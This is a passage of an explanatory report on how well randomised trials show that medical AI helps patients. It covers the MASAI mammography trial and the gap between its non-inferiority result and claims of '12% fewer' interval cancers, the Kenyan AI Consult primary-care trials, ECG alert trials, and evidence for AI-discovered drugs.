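Earlier diagnosis can also lengthen recorded survival without lengthening life. Suppose a woman finds a lump at 66 and dies of the cancer at 70. If screening had found the cancer at 63 and treatment had worked no better, she would still have died at 70, but her recorded survival would have been seven years instead of four.

Screening is also better at finding slow-growing tumours than fast-growing ones. If women have a mammogram every two years, a tumour that is visible for six years before it causes symptoms will be visible at about three screenings. One that is visible for only six months has about a one in four chance of being visible at any screening. The extra tumours that a more sensitive reader finds may therefore be mostly slow-growing.

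This also happened with older computer-aided detection software, which marked suspicious spots on mammograms and spread through clinics before deep learning. One study found 34% more in situ cancers (cancers that have not yet invaded the surrounding tissue) after clinics adopted it, with no matching rise in invasive ones. The software also caused more false alarms.

### Why interval cancers are a better measure

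An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next screening round. Interval cancers make up about 30% of cancers in screened women and tend to be aggressive, according to *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*. Radiologists missed some of them on the last mammogram, while others were not visible on it. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists looked again at the earlier scans of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers and saw signs of cancer in 31%.

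Interval cancers are a better surrogate endpoint than detection because overdiagnosis cannot reduce their number. A harmless tumour never causes symptoms, so finding it prevents no interval cancer. If AI finds dangerous tumours earlier, the number of interval cancers should fall, because some of those tumours would otherwise have caused symptoms within two years.

In the Dutch DENSE trial, an invitation to an MRI scan halved the rate of interval cancers. Tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that builds a three-dimensional image, finds more cancers than ordinary mammography, but researchers have not convincingly shown that it reduces interval cancers.

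Even so, the interval cancer rate is a stand-in for deaths. Finding a tumour a year before it would have caused symptoms helps only if earlier treatment works better.

### The MASAI trial

MASAI, short for Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence, is the first randomised trial of AI in mammography screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, its researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden to AI-supported reading or the usual reading by two radiologists. They excluded 19 women from the analysis. The Swedish Cancer Society and public funds paid for the trial.

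The software, Transpara, gave each scan in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists saw the score from the start. On scans that scored 8 or more, the software could also mark suspicious spots, and radiologists switched on these marks after looking at the scan themselves. They had instructions to call back women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

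The trial's interim report, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023), gives the results by score for the first 40,000 or so women in the AI group.

| AI score | Scans | Radiologists per scan | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 1 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 1 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 2 | 208 | 72.3 |

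The software sent 92% of scans to one radiologist each, and most of the cancers were in the scans it sent to two. The radiologists often overruled it, and across the whole trial they called back only 39% of the women whose scans it had placed in the top-risk group.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the screening results for all the women in the trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the interval cancers, the trial's primary endpoint, after at least two years of follow-up.

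| | With AI (53,043 women) | Two radiologists (52,872 women) |
|---|---|---|
| Scan readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women called back | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Women called back who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

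Screening with AI found 29% more cancers (confidence interval 9% to 51%) with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. The trial did not measure the time saved, but Lång and colleagues estimated that AI saved 4.6 months of one radiologist's work on the first 80,000 women's scans, assuming 50 scans an hour.

The AI group's higher sensitivity is weaker evidence than it looks, because finding harmless cancers also raises sensitivity. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening as a share of those cancers plus the interval cancers, which in the AI group is 338 ÷ (338 + 82) = 80.5%. If AI had found the same 262 cancers as the two radiologists plus 76 harmless ones, and had prevented no interval cancers, sensitivity would still have risen from 73.8% to 338 ÷ (338 + 93) = 78.4%.

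### Which cancers the AI group gained

Because the two groups were formed at random, about the same number of cancers should have been growing in each. Yet by the end of follow-up, doctors had diagnosed 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer were diagnosed between screening and the end of follow-up. Apart from any difference due to chance, the other 65 would have been diagnosed after follow-up ended, or never, without AI.

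Adding up the two papers' counts by type helps to show which. Luminal A has the best outlook of the breast cancer subtypes, and the other invasive subtypes tend to be more aggressive.

| Type of cancer | At screening: AI / no AI | Interval: AI / no AI | Total: AI / no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| In situ | 68 / 45 | 7 / 4 | 75 / 49 |
| Invasive, mostly luminal A | 172 / 140 | 32 / 30 | 204 / 170 |
| Invasive, other subtypes | 98 / 77 | 43 / 59 | 141 / 136 |

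Among the aggressive subtypes, the AI group had 21 more cancers found at screening and 16 fewer found afterwards, so the totals nearly match. We would expect this if AI led to earlier diagnosis of dangerous tumours. Among the in situ and luminal A cancers, the AI group had more found at screening and no fewer found later, which is consistent with slow-growing tumours, overdiagnosis or both.

Hernström and colleagues report that most of the additional invasive cancers were small and had not reached the lymph nodes. An expert panel took this as a sign of real benefit rather than overdiagnosis (*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, 2026), but overdiagnosed tumours are also usually small and confined to the breast. Tumour grade, which describes how abnormal the cells look, is more informative, and the evidence from it is mixed. The AI group had no more low-grade in situ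 cancers than the other group, which is reassuring, but 33 of its 53 additional invasive cancers were grade I, the least aggressive.

The next screening round should help to settle this. If AI merely found slow-growing cancers early, that round should find fewer cancers in the AI group.

### How "not worse" became "12% fewer"

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial. Its designers expected AI to save a lot of work, so they decided in advance to accept an interval cancer rate up to 20% higher in the AI group than in the other group, after allowing for chance.

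The measured ratio was 1.55 ÷ 1.76 = 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The trial met its target because the upper end of the interval is below 1.20. It would have shown that AI was better only if the whole interval had been below 1.00.

The trial only narrowly met its target. Two more interval cancers among the 53,043 women in the AI group would probably have made it miss. There were so few interval cancers that even an exact tie between the groups would have failed the test, because the upper end of the confidence interval would have been about 1.33.

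The "12% fewer" comes from the ratio of 0.88 and amounts to 11 fewer women with interval cancers. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this big would appear in about 41% of such trials. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, with a plausible range from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more. By the standard formula, a trial would need more than a million women to confirm a true reduction of 12%.

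Gommers and colleagues were careful about this. They called the rate non-inferior and wrote that the study was "not powered to show superiority", as Hall (2026), in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact in Reducing*, quotes them. Others were less careful:

- Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, from the university that ran the trial, listed "12 per cent fewer interval cancers" without mentioning that the gap could be due to chance.
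- The company that makes Transpara announced a 12% reduction in the headline of ScreenPoint Medical's *MASAI RCT* (2026).
- For Australian doctors, the headline was AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.
- A trade journalist wrote of "significant decreases" in Hall's *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI and Interval* (2026).
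- The summary line of AJMC's *AI-Supported Mammography Caught More Cancers During Screening* (2026) credited AI with reducing "the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%", although doctors diagnosed more cancers in the AI group.

HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) got the result right in the same space.

The AI group in the trial had 12% fewer interval cancers, and 12% is the best single estimate of the effect, but the trial does not justify the claim that "AI cuts interval cancers by 12%". It also does not justify the claim that AI cuts aggressive subtypes by 27%, a figure many reports also featured. That drop is 43 cancers against 59, a gap that chance could plausibly produce, and Gommers and colleagues reported it only descriptively.

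The trial still supports an important result. With AI, radiologists did 44% fewer readings, found more cancers and raised no more false alarms, and there were very probably not many more interval cancers.

### What MASAI leaves open

As Sánchez (2026) notes in *Augmentation or erosion?*, the MASAI trial was not designed to measure breast cancer deaths or overdiagnosis. It also covered only one screening round, and over the years radiologists might come to rely on the software or learn to use it better. Detection was 20% higher with AI in the interim report and 29% higher in the full trial, and Hernström and colleagues suggest that the gain grew because the radiologists had got used to the software.

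The trial tested one version of one product on one make of mammography machine. Sixteen radiologists, nearly all experienced, read the scans at a single centre. They called back about 2% of women, which is low by international standards. Sweden does not record ethnicity in screening, so nobody can check whether the AI worked equally well for all ethnic groups.

MASAI also provides little evidence about countries where one radiologist reads each mammogram, as is usual in the United States. Most of the reduction in reading workload in Sweden came from dropping the second reading, which single-reader programmes don't have, so any benefit in those programmes would have to come from the AI's risk scores and marks on the scan. The AI-STREAM study in South Korea tested AI with single readers, but it was not a randomised trial.

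The cost is also unsettled because the economic analysis was unfinished when the results came out. Many Swedish regions have started using AI in screening anyway, according to Lund University, partly because radiologists are scarce.

### Other mammography trials

ScreenTrustCAD, also in Sweden, had two radiologists and an AI system read the same 55,581 women's scans. *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*, a review, reports that one radiologist plus AI found 261 cancers and two radiologists found 250, a ratio of 1.04 (1.00 to 1.09). Comparing both methods on the same scans requires fewer women, but it can't show whether one method leads to fewer interval cancers than the other, because every woman had both kinds of reading.

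The gain in MASAI may have been much bigger than in ScreenTrustCAD because the software was different or because the radiologists used it differently. In MASAI, they saw the AI's scores and marks while reading the scans. In ScreenTrustCAD, the AI sent suspicious scans to a meeting of two radiologists, who then saw its findings.

Ciurescu and colleagues pooled three randomised or paired trials, including MASAI, and found that screening with AI detected 13% more cancers, with a range from 17% fewer to 55% more. Across five non-randomised studies, including PRAIM, the average increase was 22% (8% to 37%). The reviewers warn that studies without randomisation may overstate AI's benefit. This caution is sensible, although MASAI alone found a 29% increase, which is higher than either average.

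In ScreenTrustMRI, another Swedish randomised trial, AI software selects women for an additional MRI after a normal mammogram. ScienceBlog's *AI Catches More Breast Cancers and Cuts Radiologist Workload by Nearly Half* reports that further randomised trials of AI in mammography are under way in Norway, Australia and the UK. These should show whether MASAI's results hold with other radiologists and in other populations.

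### Colonoscopy

Colonoscopy trials have a similar problem with endpoints. They usually measure the adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Sánchez describes two randomised trials of AI polyp detection. The rate was 54.8% with AI and 40.4% without it in a trial of 685 patients by Repici and colleagues, and 29.1% with AI and 20.3% without it in a trial of 1,058 patients by Wang and colleagues.

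These are large effects, but much of the gain came from small growths. In the Repici trial, doctors using AI found adenomas of 5 millimetres or less in 33.7% of patients, against 26.5% without it, and adenomas of 6 to 9 millimetres in 10.6%, against 5.8%. Most adenomas this small never become cancer. Advanced adenomas matter most, and these are usually at least 10 millimetres across or have more abnormal cells. Removing small adenomas prevents some cancers, but it also means more tissue to examine and more patients who have to return for another colonoscopy.

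Neither trial measured how many patients later developed bowel cancer or died of it, which would take many thousands of patients and probably a decade or more. Colonoscopy also has no well-established equivalent of the two-year interval cancer count, because examinations are often ten years apart.

Guideline panels have therefore had to guess how much finding the additional adenomas reduces cancer. In 2025 a panel writing in the *BMJ* made a weak recommendation against routine use of AI, judging that it would make little or no difference to bowel cancer or deaths over ten years but would lead to more follow-up colonoscopies. The American Gastroenterological Association reviewed much the same trials that year and made no recommendation for or against.

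## Randomised trials of AI advice in everyday care

Screening trials count tumours and polyps because deaths take many years to appear. In an ordinary clinic, most patients get better or worse within two weeks, so researchers can phone them and ask how they are. Two studies in Kenya did this for the same AI tool. In the earlier study, clinicians made fewer errors with the tool. The later study was designed to test whether patients did better, and its results were much less clear.

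### AI Consult in Nairobi

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who train for three years and then do a one-year internship, treat most of the patients. In January 2025 Penda introduced a new version of AI Consult, a tool that runs OpenAI's GPT-4o in the background of the electronic patient record. Each time a clinician finishes part of the record, such as the symptoms or the prescription, the model checks it and returns a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians can ignore a yellow signal. They have to read a red one before continuing, but they don't have to follow its advice.

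Penda switched the tool on for about half its clinicians, chosen at random within each clinic. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without it. OpenAI recruited 108 doctors, who rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which group they came from. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The raters were strict, and these figures imply that treatment errors fell from about 57% of visits to about 49%.

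The main weakness is that the doctors rated the written record. AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more, and a fuller note can make the same care look better. By the end of the study, notes in the AI group were typically about 600 characters long, compared with 490 in the other group. Two doctors rating the same visit also agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

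The gains also depended on a campaign to get clinicians to use the tool. In the first month, clinicians who could see its red alerts left them unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about as often as those whose alerts were hidden. Treatment errors fell by only 4%, which could have been chance. Penda then began coaching clinicians and telling each one how they ranked against colleagues. The share of visits with unresolved red alerts dropped to 20% in the AI group and stayed at 40% in the other group.

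Penda phoned the patients eight days after each visit and reached about 39% of them. In the AI group 3.8% were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The Kenyan newspaper the Star headlined its report *AI tool cuts diagnostic errors by 16% in Kenyan clinics* (Marita, 2025) and wrongly said that *Nature Medicine* had published the study. The study was a preprint, and the paper that *Nature Medicine* published the following year reported a different study with a more modest result.

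### The trial that followed patients

That paper was *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026). The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the design or analysis. Two leaders of the 2025 study were among the trial's researchers and held stock options in Penda.

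Between April and July 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 of their patients. The primary endpoint was treatment failure within 14 days, defined as returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffering a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death. Staff who did not know which group patients were in phoned them on days 3 and 14, and a panel of six Kenyan family doctors judged each reported event.

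| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Death or hospital admission | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |
| Adults newly diagnosed with high blood pressure | 4.7% | 5.5% |
| Patients with fever who got antibiotics | 76% | 79% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The panel also rated the diagnoses, notes and treatment plans in 2,000 patient records, and the odds of a higher rating were about 70% greater in the AI group for each.

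The panel then reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It judged the model's advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of them and at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 4%. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought the clinician's response was justified in only 28%.

Some benefits would not have shown up in 14 days. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told NPR about a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold (Michigan Public, *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, 2026). A yellow alert prompted her to check his heart, she heard an abnormal sound, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. If she had sent him home, he might well have got over the cold and been counted as a success despite the defect.

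The model cost about 4 cents per patient, and average spending on antibiotics was about 15 cents lower in the AI group. The researchers did the spending analysis only after the trial, and the 4 cents excludes the cost of building and running the rest of the system. If the saving is real, it could be worthwhile even if patients do no better.

### Why the raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions

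The AI group had more treatment failures, 2.2% against 2.0%. But the trial's main result, an adjusted odds ratio of 0.77 (confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), favoured AI. When events are this rare, an odds ratio is close to the ratio of the two rates, so 0.77 means about 23% fewer failures after adjustment.

Both figures can be right because patients were not spread evenly. The researchers randomised clinicians, not patients, and with only 103 clinicians chance left some clinics lopsided. The Zimmerman clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other, while the Pipeline clinic contributed 90 and 585. If treatment failed more often at the clinics that supplied most of the AI group's patients, the AI group would have a higher overall rate even if the tool helped everywhere. These invented numbers show how:

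| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A: failures / patients | 84 / 3,500 (2.4%) | 60 / 2,000 (3.0%) |
| Clinic B: failures / patients | 4 / 500 (0.8%) | 20 / 2,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 88 / 4,000 (2.2%) | 80 / 4,000 (2.0%) |

In this example, the tool cuts failures by a fifth in each clinic. The AI group still has a higher failure rate overall, because seven in eight of its patients go to the clinic where failure is more common.

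Agweyu and colleagues therefore used a statistical model that allows for differences between clinics and between clinicians. This comparison is fairer than one of raw rates, and its estimate favoured AI in 14 of the 16 clinics. But the adjustment relies on the model's assumptions, and a result is weaker evidence if it changes direction when adjusted. The NPR story reported a 23% decrease that was not statistically significant and left out the raw rates. Readers need both, because someone who saw only the raw rates would have thought that the tool did slight harm.

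### How many patients a trial needs

A simple formula gives the approximate size of a trial that compares two rates:

participants per arm ≈ 16p(1 − p)/d²

Here p is the average of the two rates and d is the difference between them. The 16 comes from the usual standards of a 5% risk of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size d. Because d is squared, a trial needs four times as many patients to detect a difference half as large.

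If death or hospital admission falls from 0.4% to 0.3%, p is 0.0035 and d is 0.001. The formula then gives 16 × 0.0035 × 0.9965 ÷ 0.000001, or about 56,000 patients per arm.

Trials that randomise clinicians need more patients than trials that randomise patients individually. Patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes, so each extra one adds less information than a patient of a new clinician. The Kenyan researchers expected this clustering to raise the number of patients needed by half.

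| Change to detect | Patients per arm | Both arms | Both arms, with clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure, 2% to 1% | 2,400 | 4,700 | 7,100 |
| Treatment failure, 2% to 1.5% | 11,000 | 22,000 | 33,000 |
| Death or hospital admission, 0.4% to 0.3% | 56,000 | 112,000 | 167,000 |

The trial was designed to detect a halving of treatment failure, shown in the top row. The researchers aimed to enrol 9,000 patients, to allow for dropouts. The middle row is close to the effect they estimated, five fewer failures per 1,000 patients. Confirming an effect of that size would take a trial more than three times as large. Bilal Mateen, the trial's senior researcher, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

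More time at Penda would not have solved the problem. The allowance for clustering is based on about 90 patients per clinician, so a trial of 167,000 patients would need nearly 1,900 clinicians, and Penda has a little over 100. Randomising patients instead would avoid the clustering, but a clinician who uses the tool for one patient may remember its advice with the next. In the 2025 study, the share of visits in which the AI group's first draft triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35% over 11 weeks, which suggests that the clinicians were learning from the tool.

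### No benefit, or too small a trial?

The trial makes a very large benefit unlikely. The researchers had planned for a 50% reduction in failures, and even the favourable end of the confidence interval is a 45% reduction. The results are consistent with a modest benefit or with none. In absolute terms, the confidence interval runs from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

Several things may have hidden a real effect. Clinicians in the two groups worked side by side and could swap ideas, and a software error briefly gave some of the comparison group access to the tool. Penda had also introduced an earlier version in 2024, so some of the comparison group may already have learned from it. Penda's standards were already high because it audits its clinicians and gives them feedback. Unlike in 2025, nobody pushed the clinicians to act on the alerts.

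Other evidence also suggests that the tool changed little. Prescribing of antibiotics and malaria drugs was about the same in both groups, as was the diagnosis of high blood pressure and of malnutrition in children. Writing a fuller note can raise a doctor's rating more easily than it can improve these results. But these measures involve fewer patients, so the trial could have missed small changes.

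The most likely explanation is that most of the errors the tool prevents do not affect whether a patient recovers within two weeks. In 2025 the doctors found treatment errors in about half of all visits, yet only about 4% of the patients who answered the phone were not feeling better. Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's researchers, says in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that much of primary care deals with conditions that clear up on their own. Patients may also judge care by what they receive. In the 2025 study, those given inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those given only appropriate ones (7.9% against 12.3%).

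The 13% fall in treatment errors reported in 2025 is not a reason to expect 13% fewer sick patients. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes the choice researchers face between measuring errors in notes, which are easy to trace to the AI but may matter little to patients, and measuring deaths, which matter most but have many other causes.

### Heart alerts in Taiwan

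Deaths are much easier to study where they are common. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested an AI tool that reads electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity, and predicts which hospital patients are likely to die. The trial randomised 15,965 patients under the care of 39 doctors. Doctors received the AI's report for each patient in the AI group, plus a warning if the predicted risk was high. The warning threshold flagged roughly 10% of hospital patients.

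Within 90 days, 3.6% of the AI group and 4.3% of the other group had died, a difference of about one death for every 140 patients. The hazard ratio, which compares death rates over time, was 0.83 (confidence interval 0.70 to 0.99). When the trial came out, Topol wrote in *When medical AI is lifesaving* that none of the 88 randomised trials of medical AI published until then had used deaths as the primary endpoint.

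Most of the benefit was among patients with high-risk ECGs, who also received more intensive care in the AI group than in the control group, as one would expect if the warnings led doctors to act. But the result needs replicating. By the formula above, a trial needs about 12,400 patients per arm to detect a fall from 4.3% to 3.6%, and this one had about 8,000. Trials that are small for the effect they find, and only just reach significance, tend to overstate it. Among flagged patients, deaths from heart disease fell from 2.4% to 0.2%, which is hard to believe and probably rests on about 20 deaths in total. Lin and colleagues say that they don't fully know how the alerts reduced deaths. Several of them may also profit if hospitals outside Taiwan's military buy the software.

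Another trial used AI to spot weak pumping of the heart on the ECGs of hospital inpatients. *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* reports that 4.3% of the AI group and 4.5% of the other group died, with a hazard ratio of 1.00. Doctors ordered heart ultrasounds for 17.1% of the AI group and 17.3% of the other group, so the alerts had little chance of changing outcomes. A third trial, with 43,234 patients, used AI to detect heart attacks that need an artery opened at once. *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* reports that emergency patients typically had the procedure after 82 minutes in the AI group, against 96 without the alerts. Time to treatment is a surrogate endpoint, but a good one, because treating these heart attacks earlier saves lives.

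An alert is more likely to help when it leads to one specific, effective action. AI Consult advised on many things, from missing vital signs to the choice of antibiotic, and for most of the patients no action would have made much difference.

### What reviews of the trials show

Several groups have collected the randomised trials of medical AI and counted how many met their primary endpoint.

| Review | Trials | Met the primary endpoint | Mostly measured |
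|---|---|---|---|
| All fields, 2023 | 84 | 69 (82%) | Diagnostic accuracy, such as polyps found |
| Healthcare generally, 2026 | 54 | 40 (74%) | Mixed, often intermediate results |
| Heart disease, 2026 | 31 | 22 (71%) | Steps in care |

*Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating AI in Clinical Practice* (Han, Acosta and colleagues, 2023) found that about four in five trials succeeded. Only 55% of drug programmes pass phase 3, but most of the AI trials were easier to pass. In 55% of them, the primary endpoint was diagnostic accuracy, such as how well AI detected polyps. Only 18% used patients' behaviour or symptoms, and even that group included a trial of whether people went to an eye appointment after a referral. The typical trial had 359 patients, and 62% took place at a single centre. Four groups ran 24 of the 35 gastroenterology trials. Han and colleagues also suspect publication bias,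 since researchers are more likely to publish a trial that succeeds.

The newer reviews show the same pattern. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, the 2026 review of 54 trials, notes that several of its positive results concerned steps in care or patients' engagement, not their health. In *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care*, which covers the 31 heart trials, most successes were also on intermediate measures. One notable exception was that patients had 26% fewer major events, such as heart attacks, in the pooled trials of AI that helps doctors interpret heart images (confidence interval 4% to 42%). The reviewers rated the certainty of their evidence as low or very low throughout, and judged only seven of the 31 trials to be at low risk of bias.

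Intensive care should be the easiest place to show an effect on deaths, because so many patients die there. Munoz, Fernandez-Araujo and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care*, found ten trials with about 100,000 patients. Five trials tested AI and five tested other decision software. In eight, the software improved some step in care, such as recognising sooner that a patient was getting worse. It reduced deaths in only two, one using a sepsis prediction model and the other a machine-learning early-warning system, but those results show that software of this kind can save lives in some settings.

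Trials of language models are rarer still. Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026) used language models to sort 4,609 clinical studies of such models published between January 2022 and September 2025. Only 1,048 used data from real patients, and 19 of those were prospective randomised trials. The other 3,561 used simulated cases or exam-style questions, as did most of the comparisons with doctors. Agweyu and colleagues cite two later trials, both from 2026. One tested a chatbot that helps patients move from primary to specialist care, and the other tested a primary care chatbot designed with the community that uses it. They also describe a Japanese pilot trial in which a language model helped staff to write better notes, which is again a result about record-keeping.

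### Can trials keep pace with the models?

In April 2026 Anna Goldenberg of the University of Toronto and Jenna Wiens of the University of Michigan argued in *Nature Medicine* that in many cases nobody knows whether medical AI improves care. Researchers mostly measure how accurate a model is on old data. Goldenberg and Wiens wrote that trials of AI's effect on patients are rare because funding tends to go to building new models rather than testing them, which is slower and costlier. Becker's Hospital Review's *Viewpoint* and the newsletter Dose of AI (2026) summarise the argument.

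The existing trials fit this account. The Gates Foundation paid for the Kenyan trial. Taiwanese public bodies and a hospital paid for the ECG trial, and public funds and a cancer charity paid for MASAI, the Swedish mammography trial. OpenAI, which has a commercial interest in the tool, paid for the Kenyan study that measured errors. But funding is only part of the explanation. The Kenyan researchers had a funder and a working trial, and still decided against extending it because of the numbers and cost involved.

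Another explanation is that trials are too slow. Developers replace their models every few months, so by the time a result appears, it describes a product that few people would still choose. Nature's *Medical AI has a measurement problem* (2026) discusses how best to evaluate medical AI while the technology is changing so quickly. AI Consult, for example, used GPT-4o, which was behind OpenAI's best models when the trial ended and far behind them when the paper came out. Agweyu and colleagues call their results a "temporal benchmark" and expect newer models to do better.

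On this view, relying on benchmarks would make more sense because they take days. The computer scientist Reiter (2026), in *AI in Healthcare*, replies that benchmarks can screen out bad tools but can't identify good ones. The Kenyan results support him. Most of the advice the panel reviewed was sound, and the notes improved, but neither was enough to predict how patients would do.

A newer model would also leave much of the Kenyan result unchanged. The panel approved of 92% of the red-alert advice it reviewed, so a better model could improve only a small part of it. Better advice would not help patients who were going to recover anyway, and busy clinicians might not follow more of it. A stronger model would probably miss fewer serious problems, but the panel reviewed only red alerts, so its review did not show how many GPT-4o had missed. An old trial is therefore a better guide to whether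 clinicians follow advice and patients benefit from it than to how good the advice could be.

Much of the delay is also avoidable. The Kenyan researchers enrolled their patients in 12 weeks and followed each for two weeks. The journal received the paper five months after enrolment ended and accepted it almost six months later. The researchers could have made the main results public much sooner by posting them as a preprint as soon as they were ready.

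Hospitals could also run a series of randomised trials instead of a single one. Lin and colleagues cite earlier work on rapid randomised trials, in which a hospital switches an alert on for some patients or staff, compares the results and then tests the next version. Penda's system already has much of what this requires. Its designers made it easy to swap in another model, and it can run silently for clinicians who don't see its alerts, so a clinic can record what a new model would have advised before anyone relies on it. The 31 heart trials enrolled almost 1.7 million people in total, so large trials are possible. Most of them were easier to run than a trial at Penda would be, because Penda's tool has to change more kinds of decisions than most AI tools do.

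## Computer and laboratory evidence for AI-discovered drugs

Before a new drug reaches patients, the evidence for it comes from computers, cell cultures and animals. Investors often act on this evidence. Venture capital firms have put more than $40 billion into AI drug companies this decade (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026, *AI is not yet driving drug development*), although few of their medicines have got past phase 2.

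### What AI does before human trials

Software chooses a target by searching genetic data, cell experiments and published papers. A positive result usually means that altering the target had the intended effect in cells or animals. Evidence from human genetics is stronger. When people born with a variant of a gene have an unusual risk of the disease, drugs aimed at that gene's protein are about 2.6 times as likely to succeed in trials. The figure comes from Deep Phenotype's *Sources & Evidence*, which documents an essay by Daphne Koller, a computer scientist who founded the drug company insitro.

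Structure prediction is the use of a computer to predict a protein's shape from the sequence of its building blocks. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 did this well enough that its developers won a Nobel Prize, and AlphaFold 3 (2024) also predicts how other molecules fit against the protein. A prediction is successful if it matches a structure that researchers have measured. An accurate prediction shows chemists where a drug might fit, but not whether the drug would bind strongly or help patients.

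In screening, a model scores existing molecules and researchers test the best. Physics simulations can accurately calculate how tightly a molecule binds, but they are slow. *Boltz-2*, an open model developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), comes close to that accuracy at least 1,000 times faster. Only a laboratory test can show that a molecule binds, so the word "validated" needs checking in reports of such work. The blog post *Deep Learning for Protein-Ligand Binding* describes a search for molecules that bind a protein called TYK2, in which a computer simulation "validated" eight of Boltz-2's ten best picks.

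Other models pick compounds by their effect on whole cells. DrugReflector, described by the Shalek Lab, learned from the changes in gene activity that more than 9,500 compounds caused in 52 cell lines. A hit from such a model shows that a compound changes a cell in the desired way, even if nobody knows the compound's target.

Generative models produce new molecules. Chemists estimate that about 10⁶⁰ molecules could be drugs, while the largest physical collections hold about a billion. A positive result means that chemists made the molecule and it worked in a laboratory test. How much the AI contributed depends on how far the molecule differs from those in the model's training data.

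AI can also look for new uses for old drugs. The laboratory evidence for a new use is no stronger than for a new molecule, but doctors already know the drug's safe dose and side effects, so a trial in patients can start within months.

### Why a binding molecule is not a drug

*Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*, a review by Bender, Scannell, Shaywitz and colleagues (2026) in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery*, calls the evidence of clinically relevant impact from AI "disappointingly limited". Bender himself co-founded two companies that use computers to find drugs.

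They first argue that AI has done little to help turn molecules that bind to a target into drugs, because most of the work has gone into finding such molecules.

They also object that researchers validate the model by its score on a standard dataset, when a drug company needs to validate the process that uses it. Shaywitz suggests asking whether the model changed which experiment a team ran, which compound the team took forward or which weak project it stopped. A direct test would compare projects run with and without the model, much as trials compare doctors with and without a chatbot.

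A model can also score well for the wrong reason, as the pneumonia model did when it learned to recognise hospitals. Bender and colleagues describe a model trained to separate bitter compounds from others. The features it found most typical of bitterness were pieces of sugar rings. Many bitter compounds come from plants, and plants often attach sugars to their chemicals, so the model had mostly learned to recognise compounds from plants. Such biases are harder to spot in most drug data.

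The last part of the argument is about how well laboratory tests predict a drug's effects in patients. Biological measurements depend heavily on the cell type, the dose and even the laboratory, so combining many datasets may add little information. Primack and Rychlewski quote the chemist and blogger Derek Lowe, who writes of such data that "we don't know how to clean this stuff up".

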